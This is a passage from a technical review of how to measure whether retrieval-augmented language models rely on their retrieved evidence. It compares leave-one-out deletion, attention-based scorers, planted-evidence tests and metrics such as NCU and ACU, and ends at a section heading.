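| Combine shortcuts | More than 300 times | Mean average precision against human labels fell by 10% |

Mean average precision is high when the right sentences are near the top of the ranking. The 10% loss applies to finding sentences that people had marked as important. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that their shortcuts matched the human labels better than they matched the large model's own drops, so the loss was greater when measuring what the large model depended on.

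The shortcuts would also help SCORE less than these figures suggest. Choosing the most promising claims helps find the strongest evidence, but CU averages over every claim. Storing repeated calculations saves less when answers are long, because the answer comes after the claims and the model must reprocess it after every deletion.

The correlation of 0.97 for paragraphs also suggests that sentences within a paragraph rarely duplicated or depended on each other in HotpotQA. If they often had, the sum of their separate drops would have been a poor guide to the effect of deleting them together. The result doesn't rule out overlap between paragraphs.

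Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate every leave-one-out result without a separate run for each piece. They gradually turn down the model's attention to parts of the prompt instead of deleting them. The same calculation that models use in training then gives the immediate effect of turning down every piece at once, and random combinations of pieces provide estimates of how those effects change as the pieces fade out completely. The method relies on a stability condition, which roughly means that the more complicated effects are small. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of runs grows in proportion to

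$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

however long the prompt is. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

This could save a lot of computation when someone wants a score for each of thousands of tokens, but probably none for SCORE. Its average absolute drop is about 0.004, so an error of 0.001 would be large. For that error, the expression above is about 2,600, ignoring a constant factor, while exact results for 40 claims take 41 runs.

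Some methods avoid deletions by using attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Attention is quick to read off but is a poor guide by itself. Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention was very similar across open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, yet explained less than 1% of the variation in the drops. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead trains a scorer, AT2, to predict the effects of random deletions from attention. Once trained, AT2 can score new prompts with only one run each. *Jevidence* (2026) trains a similar scorer on leave-one-out results. Training such a scorer on a proxy would reduce the computation needed for scoring, but it would not remove any difference between the proxy and the generator.

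### Hidden reasoning

Many commercial models now write out reasoning before they answer and hide some or all of it from users. Gemini 2.5 Flash can do this, although the settings that Shomee and colleagues list don't include whether it did. If $z$ is the reasoning, the generator's probability of giving the answer $r$ is

$$P_G(r\mid C,Q)=\sum_z P_G(z\mid C,Q)\,P_G(r\mid C,Q,z),$$

where the sum covers every piece of reasoning the model might have written. A claim can affect the answer by changing the reasoning, by changing how the model answers after reasoning, or both. The proxy has no $z$, and has to predict the answer straight from the claims and the question.

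Suppose the claims report storm damage at many sites, and the question is how many lost power. The generator works through the list and answers "seventeen". A proxy that can't count that many sites in one step may assign "seventeen" a low probability with or without any particular claim. All the drops would then be close to zero, even though the generator's answer depended on every site it counted.

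Giving the proxy the original reasoning wouldn't solve this. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count items scattered through a long text. Once a model had written out its reasoning, blocking the items in the prompt left its accuracy unchanged, because it could take the answer from the reasoning. The reasoning acts as a second copy of the claims, which the evaluator hasn't deleted. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models reading finished reasoning mostly follow any answer stated in it, such as a closing "the answer is seventeen". If so, removing a claim would cause only a small drop even if that claim had determined the whole line of reasoning.

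Retrieved text can influence an answer well before the model starts writing it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), misleading evidence in the prompt led a reasoning model to adopt a planted answer. The probability of that answer typically reached 0.5 about a third of the way through the reasoning. When the prompt merely suggested an answer, this happened nearly three quarters of the way through.

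Text can also affect reasoning without contributing any information. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that the length of models' reasoning on the same mathematics problems changed significantly when the prompt contained other material. One Qwen3 model's reasoning mentioned the irrelevant text only briefly, to dismiss it, so even an evaluator who could read the hidden reasoning might miss such an effect. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which biased examples in the prompt changed models' answers but the written reasoning didn't mention the examples.

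To include a claim's effect on the reasoning, an evaluator has to rerun the generator without the claim and have it generate new reasoning.

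## Tests with planted evidence

An evaluator can test leave-one-out by building a context in which they know which documents contain the answer, then checking whether it ranks those documents first. Human ratings of whole answers and agreement between models don't show which pieces of context should have scored highest.

Liu and colleagues ran a detailed test of this kind for *The Laws of Context Allocation*, removing whole documents rather than single claims. They used questions with several correct answers from two datasets, ASQA and QAMPARI. For each question, they chose two retrieved documents that contain different correct answers, then added other documents to make a pool of up to 24.

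Suppose the question is who came up with the theory of natural selection, and the accepted answers are Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. One planted document names Darwin and the other names Wallace. Leave-one-out has to identify these two documents in the pool.

A document counts as containing an answer if the answer, or an accepted variant of it, appears there word for word. Only questions with at least four such documents qualified, which left about a fifth of ASQA and a third of QAMPARI. Liu and colleagues shuffled each pool. They kept each document's label the same after a deletion so that the model wouldn't react to renumbered citations.

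### Why the padding decides the winner

In one version of the test, the padding came from searches for unrelated questions, so the natural selection question might be padded with passages about football leagues. Liu and colleagues compared leave-one-out with two simple methods that don't involve the answering model. The first, BM25, is a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The second turns the question and the document into vectors and measures how similar they are. In pools of 24 documents, both simple methods had an AUROC close to 1.0, while leave-one-out had 0.829.

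In another version, the padding passages came from searches for the same question but didn't contain or imply a correct answer. A passage about how peppered moths evolved darker wings would qualify. In pools of three documents, BM25 scored 0.444 and vector similarity 0.484, both slightly worse than chance. Leave-one-out scored 0.876 in those pools and 0.824 in pools of 24, almost the same as with unrelated padding.

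The planted documents match the question equally well in both versions, but the padding matches it better in one than in the other. BM25 and vector similarity measure whether a document is on the right topic, which is enough to distinguish a passage that names Darwin from one about football, but not from one about moths. Leave-one-out measures how much the probability of the answer changes when a passage is deleted, and deleting the moth passage should affect the probability of "Charles Darwin" about as little as deleting the football passage. BM25 and vector similarity may have fallen slightly below 0.5 because a passage that ranks high in a search without containing the answer has to match the question in some other way.

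*SPECTRA* (2026) shows the same dependence on padding in artificial document collections. It scored search methods with a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant documents come first. The same BM25 formula scored 0.999 when unrelated documents rarely contained words from the query's topic and 0.434 when they often did, so the difference came entirely from the collection. *DATE-LM* (2025) found a similar fault in earlier tests of methods that trace a model's facts back to its training data. The supporting texts often shared wording with the facts, so BM25 scored well without tracing anything.

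Same-question padding is therefore the better test, and closer to real retrieval, where every document comes from a search for the user's question. Evaluators also need to make sure that the two kinds of padding differ only in topic. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, does this by reusing on-topic distractors from some questions as random distractors for others. The two kinds therefore have similar lengths, with medians of 84 and 86 pages when there are two distractors.

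Even with an AUROC of 0.824, about four of the 22 padding documents in a pool of 24 would outrank a planted document on average. Some of these rankings may not be mistakes about reliance, since a model that already knew the answer wouldn't need the planted document.

The larger problem is that a plain text search would do better. Searching the pool for "Charles Darwin" and "Alfred Russel Wallace" would find both planted documents and none of the padding, because Liu and colleagues chose the documents by that rule. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, the labels are corroborative. The test shows that leave-one-out responds to the answer in a document and not just to its topic, as any measure of reliance must. But a method that only detected support would also pass, so the test can't show that leave-one-out detects what caused an answer. Abbas and colleagues found that passage-level methods like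 leave-one-out reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67 on the harder task of telling whether a fact came from the context or from memory.

### Pools that repeat the answers

Search results often repeat an answer, so Liu and colleagues also padded pools with documents that repeat the planted ones. If three documents name Darwin, calling any one of them the planted document is arbitrary. Liu and colleagues therefore measured coverage, the fraction of the planted answers that appear in the top-ranked documents. If the planted answers are Darwin and Wallace, coverage is 1 when the top two documents include both names and 0.5 when they include only Darwin.

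Across 1,200 test conditions, leave-one-out covered 0.792 of the answers, 0.144 more than a random ranking. ContextCite, which fits a formula to the results of random deletions, covered 0.105 more than random. BM25 covered 0.014 less than random, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The random ranking had a coverage of 0.648, which is high because so many documents contained an answer. If half the documents in a large pool named Darwin and half named Wallace, two random picks would include both names half the time and only one name the other half, for an average coverage of 0.75. Leave-one-out closed about 41% of the gap between random and perfect coverage, and ContextCite closed about 30%.

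This result is better than duplicates would lead us to expect, since removing one of two identical claims causes no drop. But two passages that name Darwin are rarely identical. One may be clearer about the fact, or include details that also appear in the answer, so deleting it still lowers the confidence a little. The coverage measure also only requires leave-one-out to rank one Darwin document and one Wallace document above the rest, and a tiny drop is enough for that. The result therefore supports using leave-one-out to rank overlapping documents, but it doesn't show that the sizes of their drops are right.

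### Deletion, replacement and placebos

Liu and colleagues found that replacing documents with neutral text instead of deleting them made little difference to the coverage or to how quickly the signal weakened as the pool grew. The elasticity, the percentage change in the signal for each 1% increase in pool size, was −0.104 with deletion and −0.112 with replacement, so the way deletion shifts the remaining text doesn't explain why the signal weakens in larger pools.

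Deletion and replacement can give very different results on other kinds of text. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of how language models classify text by deleting or replacing words. On long film reviews, the explanations for one Llama model had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. On a task with short texts, deletion gave the higher rate, by as much as 44 percentage points. Those tests can remove most of a text. Removing one document from 24 leaves an ordinary prompt, so there is less reason to expect such differences in retrieval, but anyone who removes claims from a very short list should still check for them.

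An evaluator needs something like a placebo to see how large a drop can be when the missing material was irrelevant, because neutral text doesn't show this. *Compared to What?* (2026) suggests rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, and altering about as many tokens as the real intervention does, since larger changes probably disturb the output more. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) compares deleting the passage of interest with a "sham" deletion.

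Unrelated documents added as padding are a poor test of ranking but a good placebo. Liu and colleagues set a cut-off that only 5% of unrelated documents exceeded, then counted how many documents from the same search exceeded it despite containing no correct answer. Up to 37% did when the model wrote its own answer for each pool. The rate fell back to about the intended 5% when the researchers scored the same fixed text for every pool.

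Both procedures keep the answer fixed while deleting documents, but they differ in whether the padding could have influenced that answer. Liu and colleagues give two explanations for the 37%. The more convincing one is that the padding may have shaped the answer. A model asked about natural selection may well add a sentence about moths if the prompt contains a passage on moths, and the passage's positive leave-one-out score would then be correct. They also partly blame answer length, because models wrote longer and more cautious answers when they had more documents, which shrinks the drop per token. But smaller drops would put fewer documents over a cut-off, not more.

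The 37% is therefore not a true false-positive rate. SCORE's generators also write freely, so removing a claim that doesn't contain the main answer can still correctly produce a positive drop. The fixed text gives a cleaner test of the measurement, but the model might never have written it from that pool.

### Why measured use falls in longer contexts

Liu and colleagues also applied a cut-off to the leave-one-out scores to count how many documents a model used. The share of documents used fell as the pool grew, with an elasticity of −0.68. The share is therefore proportional to $k^{-0.68}$, where $k$ is the number of documents, so doubling the number of documents multiplies the share by about 0.62. The −0.68 is a different statistic from the −0.104 and −0.112 above.

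Suppose a model uses three of five documents. With an elasticity of −0.68, the figures for longer contexts would be:

| Documents in the prompt | Share used | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 23% | 4.7 |
| 40 | 15% | 5.8 |

The share of documents used falls by three quarters while the number used nearly doubles. The pattern was the same with real search results. Liu and colleagues limited the overlap between documents and found that models used 57.5% of a pool of two (about 1.2 documents) and 16.4% of a pool of 24 (about 3.9). The elasticity was −0.53 in these pools and −0.67 in pools where many documents repeated the same answers.

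The share would fall even for a perfect reader, so the evidence doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that this decline is a fundamental limit on how models attend to text. If a pool of $k$ documents holds exactly two useful ones, a reader who uses only those two uses a share of $2/k$, which has an elasticity of −1. By that standard, an elasticity of −0.68 is too shallow.

Real search results also get worse further down the list. In ASQA, 47% of the documents in the top five places contained a correct answer, compared with 21% of those in places 11 to 30. To show that attention itself weakens, researchers would need to lengthen the context while keeping the proportion of useful documents the same.

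The cut-off may also contribute to the decline, because Liu and colleagues obtained −0.68 with cut-offs that don't shrink as the context grows. Leave-one-out scores in this study are shares that add up to 100%, so the average share shrinks as documents are added. If five documents contribute equally, each has a share of 20%, and if twenty do, each has 5%. A constant cut-off of 10% would count all five as used but none of the twenty.

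Other cut-offs shrink as the number of documents, $k$, grows. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* counts a piece of context as used if its share is at least $1/k$. For answers that the model writes freely, Liu and colleagues use $0.555k^{-0.633}$. Both cut-offs are about 20% with five documents. With 24 documents, they are 4.2% and 7.4%, so a document with a 5% share counts as used under the first but not the second.

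### Counting what was used instead of averaging

For all its dependence on the cut-off, counting avoids one weakness of SCORE's average. The version that Liu and colleagues call the evidence coverage rate compares each score with the largest one. For a single answer, it is

$$\frac{\text{number of documents with } a_d\ge\theta\max_{d'}a_{d'}}{\text{number of documents shown}},$$

where $a_d$ is the score of document $d$ and $\theta$ is a threshold such as 0.1. When a system produces several answers in a row, a document counts as used if it reaches the threshold for any of them.

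The same calculation works for claims, and it can separate lists that have the same relative CU:

| Relative drops for twenty claims | Relative CU | Evidence coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every claim | 1% | 100% |
| 20% for one claim, 0% for the rest | 1% | 5% |
| 0.01% for every claim | 0.01% | 100% |

The last row shows a problem with comparing drops only with each other. A model that ignored its context could score 100% if every deletion changed the answer by the same tiny amount. Requiring each drop to exceed the drop from a placebo deletion would prevent this.

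Adding irrelevant documents lowers the evidence coverage rate, a weakness it shares with the average. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues had models answer each question five times. Ordinary retrieval showed the same five documents every time, and the models used 2.9 of them, or 58%. With five new documents each time, the models saw 25 and used 9.4, or 37%. But the five answers together contained 30% of the correct answers instead of 24%, so the number of documents used is more informative here than the share.

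Support for the rate as a measure of real use is mixed. The rate had a correlation of 0.65 with the judgements of a language model that assessed 858 documents without knowing which system had produced the answers. However, vector similarity matched the judge's assessments of individual documents equally well overall, and leave-one-out was better only at identifying the main source. Across systems answering the same question, the rate had a correlation of only 0.10 with the share of correct answers found. Systems with higher rates also tended to follow the wording of their sources slightly less closely, with a correlation of −0.17.

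### The claims about search systems

Liu and colleagues draw much broader conclusions than these tests support. They argue that search systems should ask a model for several answers from small sets of documents instead of one answer from a large set. Using twelve rounds instead of one, with new documents each time, increased the share of correct answers that were found by 17 to 21 percentage points. They counted correct answers by looking for known ones in the text, so this result doesn't depend on leave-one-out or support it.

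One experiment connects the two. Liu and colleagues built a scheduler that chooses the documents for each round and avoids topics that leave-one-out indicates the model has already used. It found 1.4 percentage points more of the correct answers than a scheduler that assumed the model used every document it saw. Replacing leave-one-out with vector similarity removed the gain. This is useful evidence because it doesn't rely on labels for individual documents, but the effect is small. For one Qwen model, only two of the four tasks improved.

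The scheduler also found no more correct answers than showing new documents every time (30.0% against 30.3%), but knowing what the model had used reduced the number of documents needed from 25 to about 11.

### From documents to claims

In a claim-level test, the padding claims should be on the same topic as the answer, just as padding documents should be. Otherwise the test is too easy, because almost any method can find the only claim about Darwin in a list of claims about football.

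The figures don't carry over to removing single claims. Deleting a document removes every fact in it along with its wording, so the effect should be larger and easier to distinguish from noise than the effect of deleting one claim. A pool of 24 documents could easily produce more than a hundred claims, which creates more chances for a small disturbance to rank a wrong claim above the right one. But a good list of claims states each fact once, so repeated answers should cause less trouble than they do among documents. The planted answers were also names and short phrases, while SCORE's answers run to several paragraphs.

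The tests also provide little evidence about CU itself. AUROC and coverage depend only on how documents rank within a pool, so they don't show whether an average drop of 2% means more reliance than one of 1%. Because Liu and colleagues set negative drops to zero, their results can't show whether a claim that makes the answer less probable, like the Wallace claim, is a distraction.

*Jevidence* provides the most relevant results for claim-sized pieces of text. It divided documents into sentences and table rows, with a median length of 19 words, and tested whether several methods could find the ones that people had marked as evidence. Each of the 3,279 questions had a fixed set of possible answers, so the drop was in the probability of one option and couldn't be diluted by a long answer.

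Across eight models, the unit with the largest leave-one-out drop was marked evidence 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 39% for BM25's top choice and 10% for a random one. But the AUROC of leave-one-out was 0.72 to 0.79, about the same as BM25's 0.78. Both results make sense if leave-one-out finds one important sentence and little else. For example, if a document has two marked sentences, and one ranks first while the other is placed at random among the unmarked ones, the AUROC is 0.75 on average. Leave-one-out may therefore be better at finding the strongest claim than at ranking the whole list, which is a concern for a score that averages over the whole list.

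BM25 did much better here than with same-question padding, probably because an ordinary document mixes sentences on the question's topic with sentences on other topics. Its top choice was right 73% of the time on short reading-comprehension passages but 18% of the time on reports of clinical trials. ContextCite, with 128 random deletions per question, beat leave-one-out on both measures for all eight models. Liu and colleagues found the reverse with repeated documents, so neither method is clearly better in general.

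*Jevidence* also examined where leave-one-out failed, using two of the models. Leave-one-out was 1 to 5 percentage points behind the study's own attention-based scorer on questions where deleting a marked sentence lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, and 20 to 42 points behind on the rest. In some of the remaining questions, several sentences contained the same evidence, so leave-one-out missed evidence the model may have relied on. In others, the model didn't need the document, so a low score for the marked sentence correctly reflected how little the model relied on it.

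The labels count both cases as failures. To tell them apart, *Jevidence* also deleted all the marked sentences together and, when that made little difference, deleted the whole document. A test with planted claims could do the same with two extra runs per answer, one without the planted claims and one without any claims.

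## Comparing answers with and without the evidence

Removing all the claims at once takes only one more run and gives $f(\varnothing)$, the model's confidence in the same answer with no retrieved text. The total gain from the evidence is $f(C)-f(\varnothing)$. This correctly includes duplicate claims, which single-claim removal can miss, and joint evidence, which single-claim removal can count twice. However, it doesn't show which claims were responsible for the gain.

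Other studies remove evidence and let the model write a new answer. This tests reliance more directly, because the evaluator can see whether the answer changes.

### Measuring the total gain

Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, measures the gain in average log-probability per token. In the notation used so far, the raw score is

$$\ln f(C)-\ln f(\varnothing).$$

This is the per-token log-probability drop with the whole context removed instead of one claim. The normalized context utilization (NCU) divides the raw score by the model's uncertainty without the context:

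$$NCU=\frac{\ln f(C)-\ln f(\varnothing)}{-\ln f(\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible gain, since confidence can't rise above 1. The formula adds a tiny constant, such as 0.00001, to avoid dividing by zero, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. An NCU of 1 means that the context made the model certain, and 0 means that the context left its confidence unchanged or lowered it.

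Unlike SCORE, Or scores the known correct answer rather than the one the model gave. So if the context misleads a model into a confident error, the model's NCU will be low even though it relied heavily on the context.

Suppose an evaluator gives four models a passage about who published *The Origin of Species* and scores the answer "John Murray". The last column gives the relative drop in score when the evaluator removes the passage.

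| Model | Confidence without context | Confidence with context | Raw score | NCU | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 75% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 50% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 5% |
| D | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 (−9.5 before limiting) | −10% |

NCU ranks C highest and the relative drop ranks A highest. NCU is the share of the model's doubt that the context removed, while the relative drop is the share of its confidence that would disappear without the context. The relative drop is a closer measure of reliance, because C would almost certainly answer "John Murray" either way. NCU is more useful for comparing how well models with different amounts of parametric knowledge read the same passage.

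The relative drop is unstable for very improbable answers, while NCU can become hugely negative when the answer was nearly certain without the context.

Or's experiments tested three Qwen2.5 models and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The average NCU was about 0.86 for the Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, 0.87 for the one with 72 billion, and 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the limits, GPT-4o-mini's average was −7,779, which Or attributes to near-zero denominators. An answer whose confidence fell from almost 1 to 0.01 would score about −460,000, so roughly 50 such answers among the 3,000 could have caused this.

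Or concludes that small models extract facts from text as well as large ones. The three Qwen scores support this for short answers, but GPT-4o-mini's lower score is harder to interpret because the model performed best without any context. If a model starts at 0.999, a fall to 0.998 is enough to make the NCU zero.

### Removing the context can change the task

Many RAG prompts instruct the model to answer only from the supplied text, which makes no sense when no text is supplied. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much this instruction can matter, in a small study of a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 37 distinct questions. The model answered correctly 77.6% of the time with retrieved passages, and 83.7% of the time with no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge. With three true but irrelevant passages and the original instruction, it declined to answer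 in all 147 runs.

Retrieval therefore appears to lower the score by 6 percentage points or raise it by 78, depending on what replaces the retrieved passages. The comparison with irrelevant passages mostly measures how well the model follows the instruction, since it could clearly answer many of the questions without retrieval. An evaluator who deletes every claim but keeps such an instruction would have the same problem, because the probability of any substantive answer may fall sharply. Deleting one claim of forty is less likely to cause such a drop.

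A careful test should remove the evidence in more than one way. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) uses separate conditions with no evidence, neutral text and partial evidence. It pads the partial evidence to within 10% of the length of the complete evidence, so any difference between the answers in those two conditions is unlikely to come from length.

New answers also vary by chance. When Fasolino ran each prompt twice with a little randomness in the choice of words, the two answers were identical in 88.4% of 147 pairs, although correctness changed in only one pair. Scoring a fixed answer avoids this variation.

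### The four-condition protocol

A comparison of all the context with none can't separate a search that missed the evidence from a model that failed to use it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, does this by asking each question under four conditions:

- **No evidence:** the question alone.
- **Isolated evidence:** only the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer.
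- **Full context:** those passages together with all the distractors.
- **Retrieved evidence:** the parts of the full context that a search selects.

The model writes a new answer each time, and Xia scores it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far its words match those of the correct answer. If $S$ is the score under a given condition, the share of the possible gain that the model recovered is

$$\frac{S_{\text{condition}}-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{isolated}}-S_{\text{none}}}.$$

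Like NCU, this ratio divides by the possible improvement, but its upper reference is the model's own result with isolated evidence instead of perfect certainty. The ratio is useful only if the model does better with isolated evidence than with no evidence.

Xia collected 18,000 answers from five open models. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters:

| Questions | No evidence | Isolated | Full | Retrieved | Recovered, full | Recovered, retrieved |
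|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.903 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 58% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 91% | 64% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.186 | 0.774 | 0.549 | 0.378 | 61% | 38% |

The recovered shares differ slightly from what the formula gives for the scores in the same row, because Xia averages over groups of similar questions and leaves out groups where isolated evidence didn't help. For the three main models, this excluded 9 or 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups. The excluded groups all consisted of questions that compare two things, on which the models already scored 0.70 to 0.78 without evidence.

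All five models scored higher with retrieved evidence than with the full context on the synthetic questions, but lower on the other two sets, whose questions need facts from several passages. The search kept only three chunks of text and often missed one of those facts. A stronger search that kept 16 chunks raised Qwen2.5's HotpotQA score from 0.590 to as much as 0.663, still below its score with the full context. Claim removal can't detect this kind of failure because an evaluator can't remove a claim that the search never found.

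The synthetic results are less convincing. In a further test, Qwen2.5 recovered 100% of the gain from full contexts of 4,000 tokens, 60% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 16% at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, it recovered almost none of the gain when the evidence was in the first 80% of the text, 43% when it was in the next 10%, and 100% when it was in the last 10%. Xia interprets this as a failure to find and use evidence in long inputs.

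However, the numbers are almost exactly what we would expect if the software had passed only the last 4,800 or so tokens to the model. That would keep 60% of evenly spread evidence at 8,000 tokens, 30% at 16,000 and 15% at 32,000. Xia set the limit to 32,768 tokens, so this shouldn't have happened, but the match is close enough to cast doubt on the synthetic full-context scores. The HotpotQA scores look sound, because the model did nearly as well there with the full context as with isolated evidence.

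The protocol needs correct answers and annotated evidence, which SCORE's questions lack. It also measures correctness, so if removing the evidence turns one wrong answer into another, the score may not change even though the model relied on the evidence.

### Real passages and synthetic ones

The choice of passages also affects the results of such tests. Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID, their set of 5,490 pairs of fact-checked statements and web passages, with two popular synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA. CounterFact uses one-line facts made from templates, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". ConflictQA uses longer passages, many written by a language model.

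A model judges each statement with and without the passage by answering "True", "False" or "None". For each of these words $t$, let $p$ be its probability without the passage and $q$ its probability with it. The scaled change is

$$\Delta(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q-p}{1-p} & \text{if } q\ge p,\\[2ex]\dfrac{q-p}{p} & \text{if } q<p.\end{cases}$$

Accumulated context usage (ACU) adds the change for the word that the passage favours and subtracts the changes for the other two. The published formula then divides the total by three, but the reported scores are undivided, so they range from −3 to 3. ACU divides each rise in a word's probability by the largest possible rise, and each fall by the largest possible fall. This keeps the score bounded and avoids the huge negative values that unbounded NCU can give.

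In one example, the headquarters of the Danish Outdoor Council is in Perth according to the statement and in Copenhagen according to the passage. Adding the passage raised Llama's probability of "False" from 0.69 to 0.84 and lowered that of "None" from 0.17 to 0.15 and that of "True" from 0.14 to 0.01. The ACU is about 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.93, or 1.5. This is half the maximum, even though "False" was the most probable answer with and without the passage. ACU therefore measures how much the passage changed the probabilities, not whether the answer depended on it.

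Hagström and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and an older model, Pythia 6.9B:

| Dataset | Llama, supporting passages | Llama, refuting passages | Pythia, supporting passages | Pythia, refuting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| ConflictQA | 1.65 | −0.22 | 1.75 | −0.66 |
| DRUID | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

The synthetic tests suggest that models follow passages that support a statement but resist those that refute it, and sometimes move away from them. With DRUID's real passages, neither average is negative, and Llama follows refuting passages more than supporting ones.

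One likely reason is that the two datasets differ in how often their passages contradict the model's own answer. An earlier Llama model wrote ConflictQA's statements, and 71% of ConflictQA's refuting passages contradicted the answer Llama gave without a passage. In DRUID, only 7% did. A model can easily appear to use a passage that agrees with the answer it would have given anyway.

Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic data inflates measured context use, but their main results don't show this consistently. Llama's measured context use, averaged over all types of passage, was higher on DRUID (0.84) than on CounterFact (0.74) or ConflictQA (0.71), though they had tuned Llama's prompts on DRUID examples to maximize context use. With these prompts, Llama also has to judge whether the statement is true when there is no passage, but whether the passage supports it when there is one,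 so part of the measured change may come from the different question.

With simpler prompts that ask about truth both times, Llama's averages were 0.34 on DRUID, 0.57 on CounterFact and 0.56 on ConflictQA. This is probably the fairer comparison, and it supports their conclusion for Llama.

### Removing one item and answering again

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, remove a single passage and have the model answer again, which combines the precision of leave-one-out with a direct check on the answer. They also try duplicating the passage and replacing it with one that doesn't support the answer. They designed CUE-R with multi-step retrieval in mind, but their experiments use one search per question, with five passages.

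On 200 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters gave these results:

| Change to the context | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.5% |
| One passage duplicated | 58.5% |
| One passage removed | 28.5% |
| One passage replaced | 27.0% |

In a separate run with no passages, 22% of answers were correct, so removing one passage caused most of the drop in accuracy that removing all of them did. But Jain and Vedam preferred to remove a passage that the model's output identified as used and that annotators had marked as support. Removing most other passages would matter much less.

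CUE-R also measures changes in the model's self-reported confidence and in the list of passages it says it used. These changes can reveal an effect when the answer stays the same, but half of the combined score for changed behaviour depends on the list, which has to change when the evaluator removes a passage on it.

Jain and Vedam then tested 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. Removing the first passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. The joint effect is smaller than these averages suggest, because the drop from removing both passages exceeded the larger of the two single drops by only 0.046 on average. For most questions, one passage mattered much more than the other, but it wasn't always the same one.

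In seven of the 51 questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did not harm the answer, but removing both did. Jain and Vedam call these passages complementary and take them as a sign that supports can be jointly necessary. But the passages are substitutes, since either one was enough. Leave-one-out would have missed the model's reliance on the evidence in all seven questions.

*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) accounts for substitutes by removing every document the model cited. This works only if the model cited every copy of the evidence. The paper separately tests whether the cited documents are enough by removing all the others.

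When a system searches several times, a passage can also matter because of what it leads the system to look up next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search finds a passage that names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The system then searches for her name and finds a second passage that gives her party. If an evaluator deletes the first passage from the final prompt, the answer may not change, because the second passage contains it, even though the system needed the first passage to find the second.

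Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted each document when the system first read it, then reran the rest of the search. They combined three effects into one score: a worse final answer, worse results from the next search, and more steps. They also tested whether each document by itself helped a model answer the question. Across 23,322 deletions from 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the correlation between the two measures was −0.026. For 35.7% of documents, deletion hurt the search even though the document alone didn't help the model answer.

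That share is probably too high. Any deletion can slightly change the search, and some of these changes will make the result worse by chance. These chance effects would also push the correlation towards zero. The Lingle example is still a good reason to rerun the search when measuring reliance in multi-step systems.

### Running both tests

Single-claim removal and whole-context removal are most useful together. Suppose someone asks when a local bridge will reopen, and the model answers "14 May", a date it couldn't have learned in training. The list contains five claims:

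- The bridge will reopen on 14 May.
- Buses will return to the bridge when it reopens on 14 May.
- The road diversion will end on 14 May, when the bridge reopens.
- The repairs cost £2 million.
- The bridge dates from 1931.

The confidence is 0.90 with all five claims and 0.02 with none, a relative drop of 98% and an NCU of 0.97, so the answer depends almost entirely on the context. Single deletions don't show this dependence, because removing any one of the first three claims only lowers the confidence to 0.89, a relative drop of about 1.1%, and removing either of the others leaves it at 0.90. The resulting relative CU of 0.7% would make it seem that the model hardly used the context.

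The two tests can combine in four ways:

| Drop without any claims | Largest single-claim drop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The answer depends on the context, and on that claim in particular |
| Large | Near zero | Several claims repeat the evidence, or many claims each add a little |
| Near zero | Near zero | The model would have given the answer anyway |
| Near zero | Large | Claims pull in opposite directions and cancel out |

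The last row shows that whole-context removal can also miss a model's reliance on a claim. Suppose a weaker model has a confidence of 0.5 in "Charles Darwin" with no context. With only the Wallace claim, its confidence falls to 0.2, and adding the author claim brings it back to 0.5. Removing both claims leaves the confidence unchanged, but removing only the author claim lowers it by 60%.

Shomee and colleagues' small average drops fit either of the middle two rows. Scoring each answer once more with no claims would help separate these explanations and take only 2,824 extra runs for each scoring model.

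## Tests with edited facts and facts the model already knows

If a model already knows the answer, deleting one or all of the retrieved claims may hardly lower its confidence, even if it took the answer from the prompt when the claims were there. Two experiments address this problem. One edits a fact in the retrieved text to test whether the answer changes with it, and the other leaves the text unchanged and teaches the facts to the model.

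### Replacing a fact in the passages

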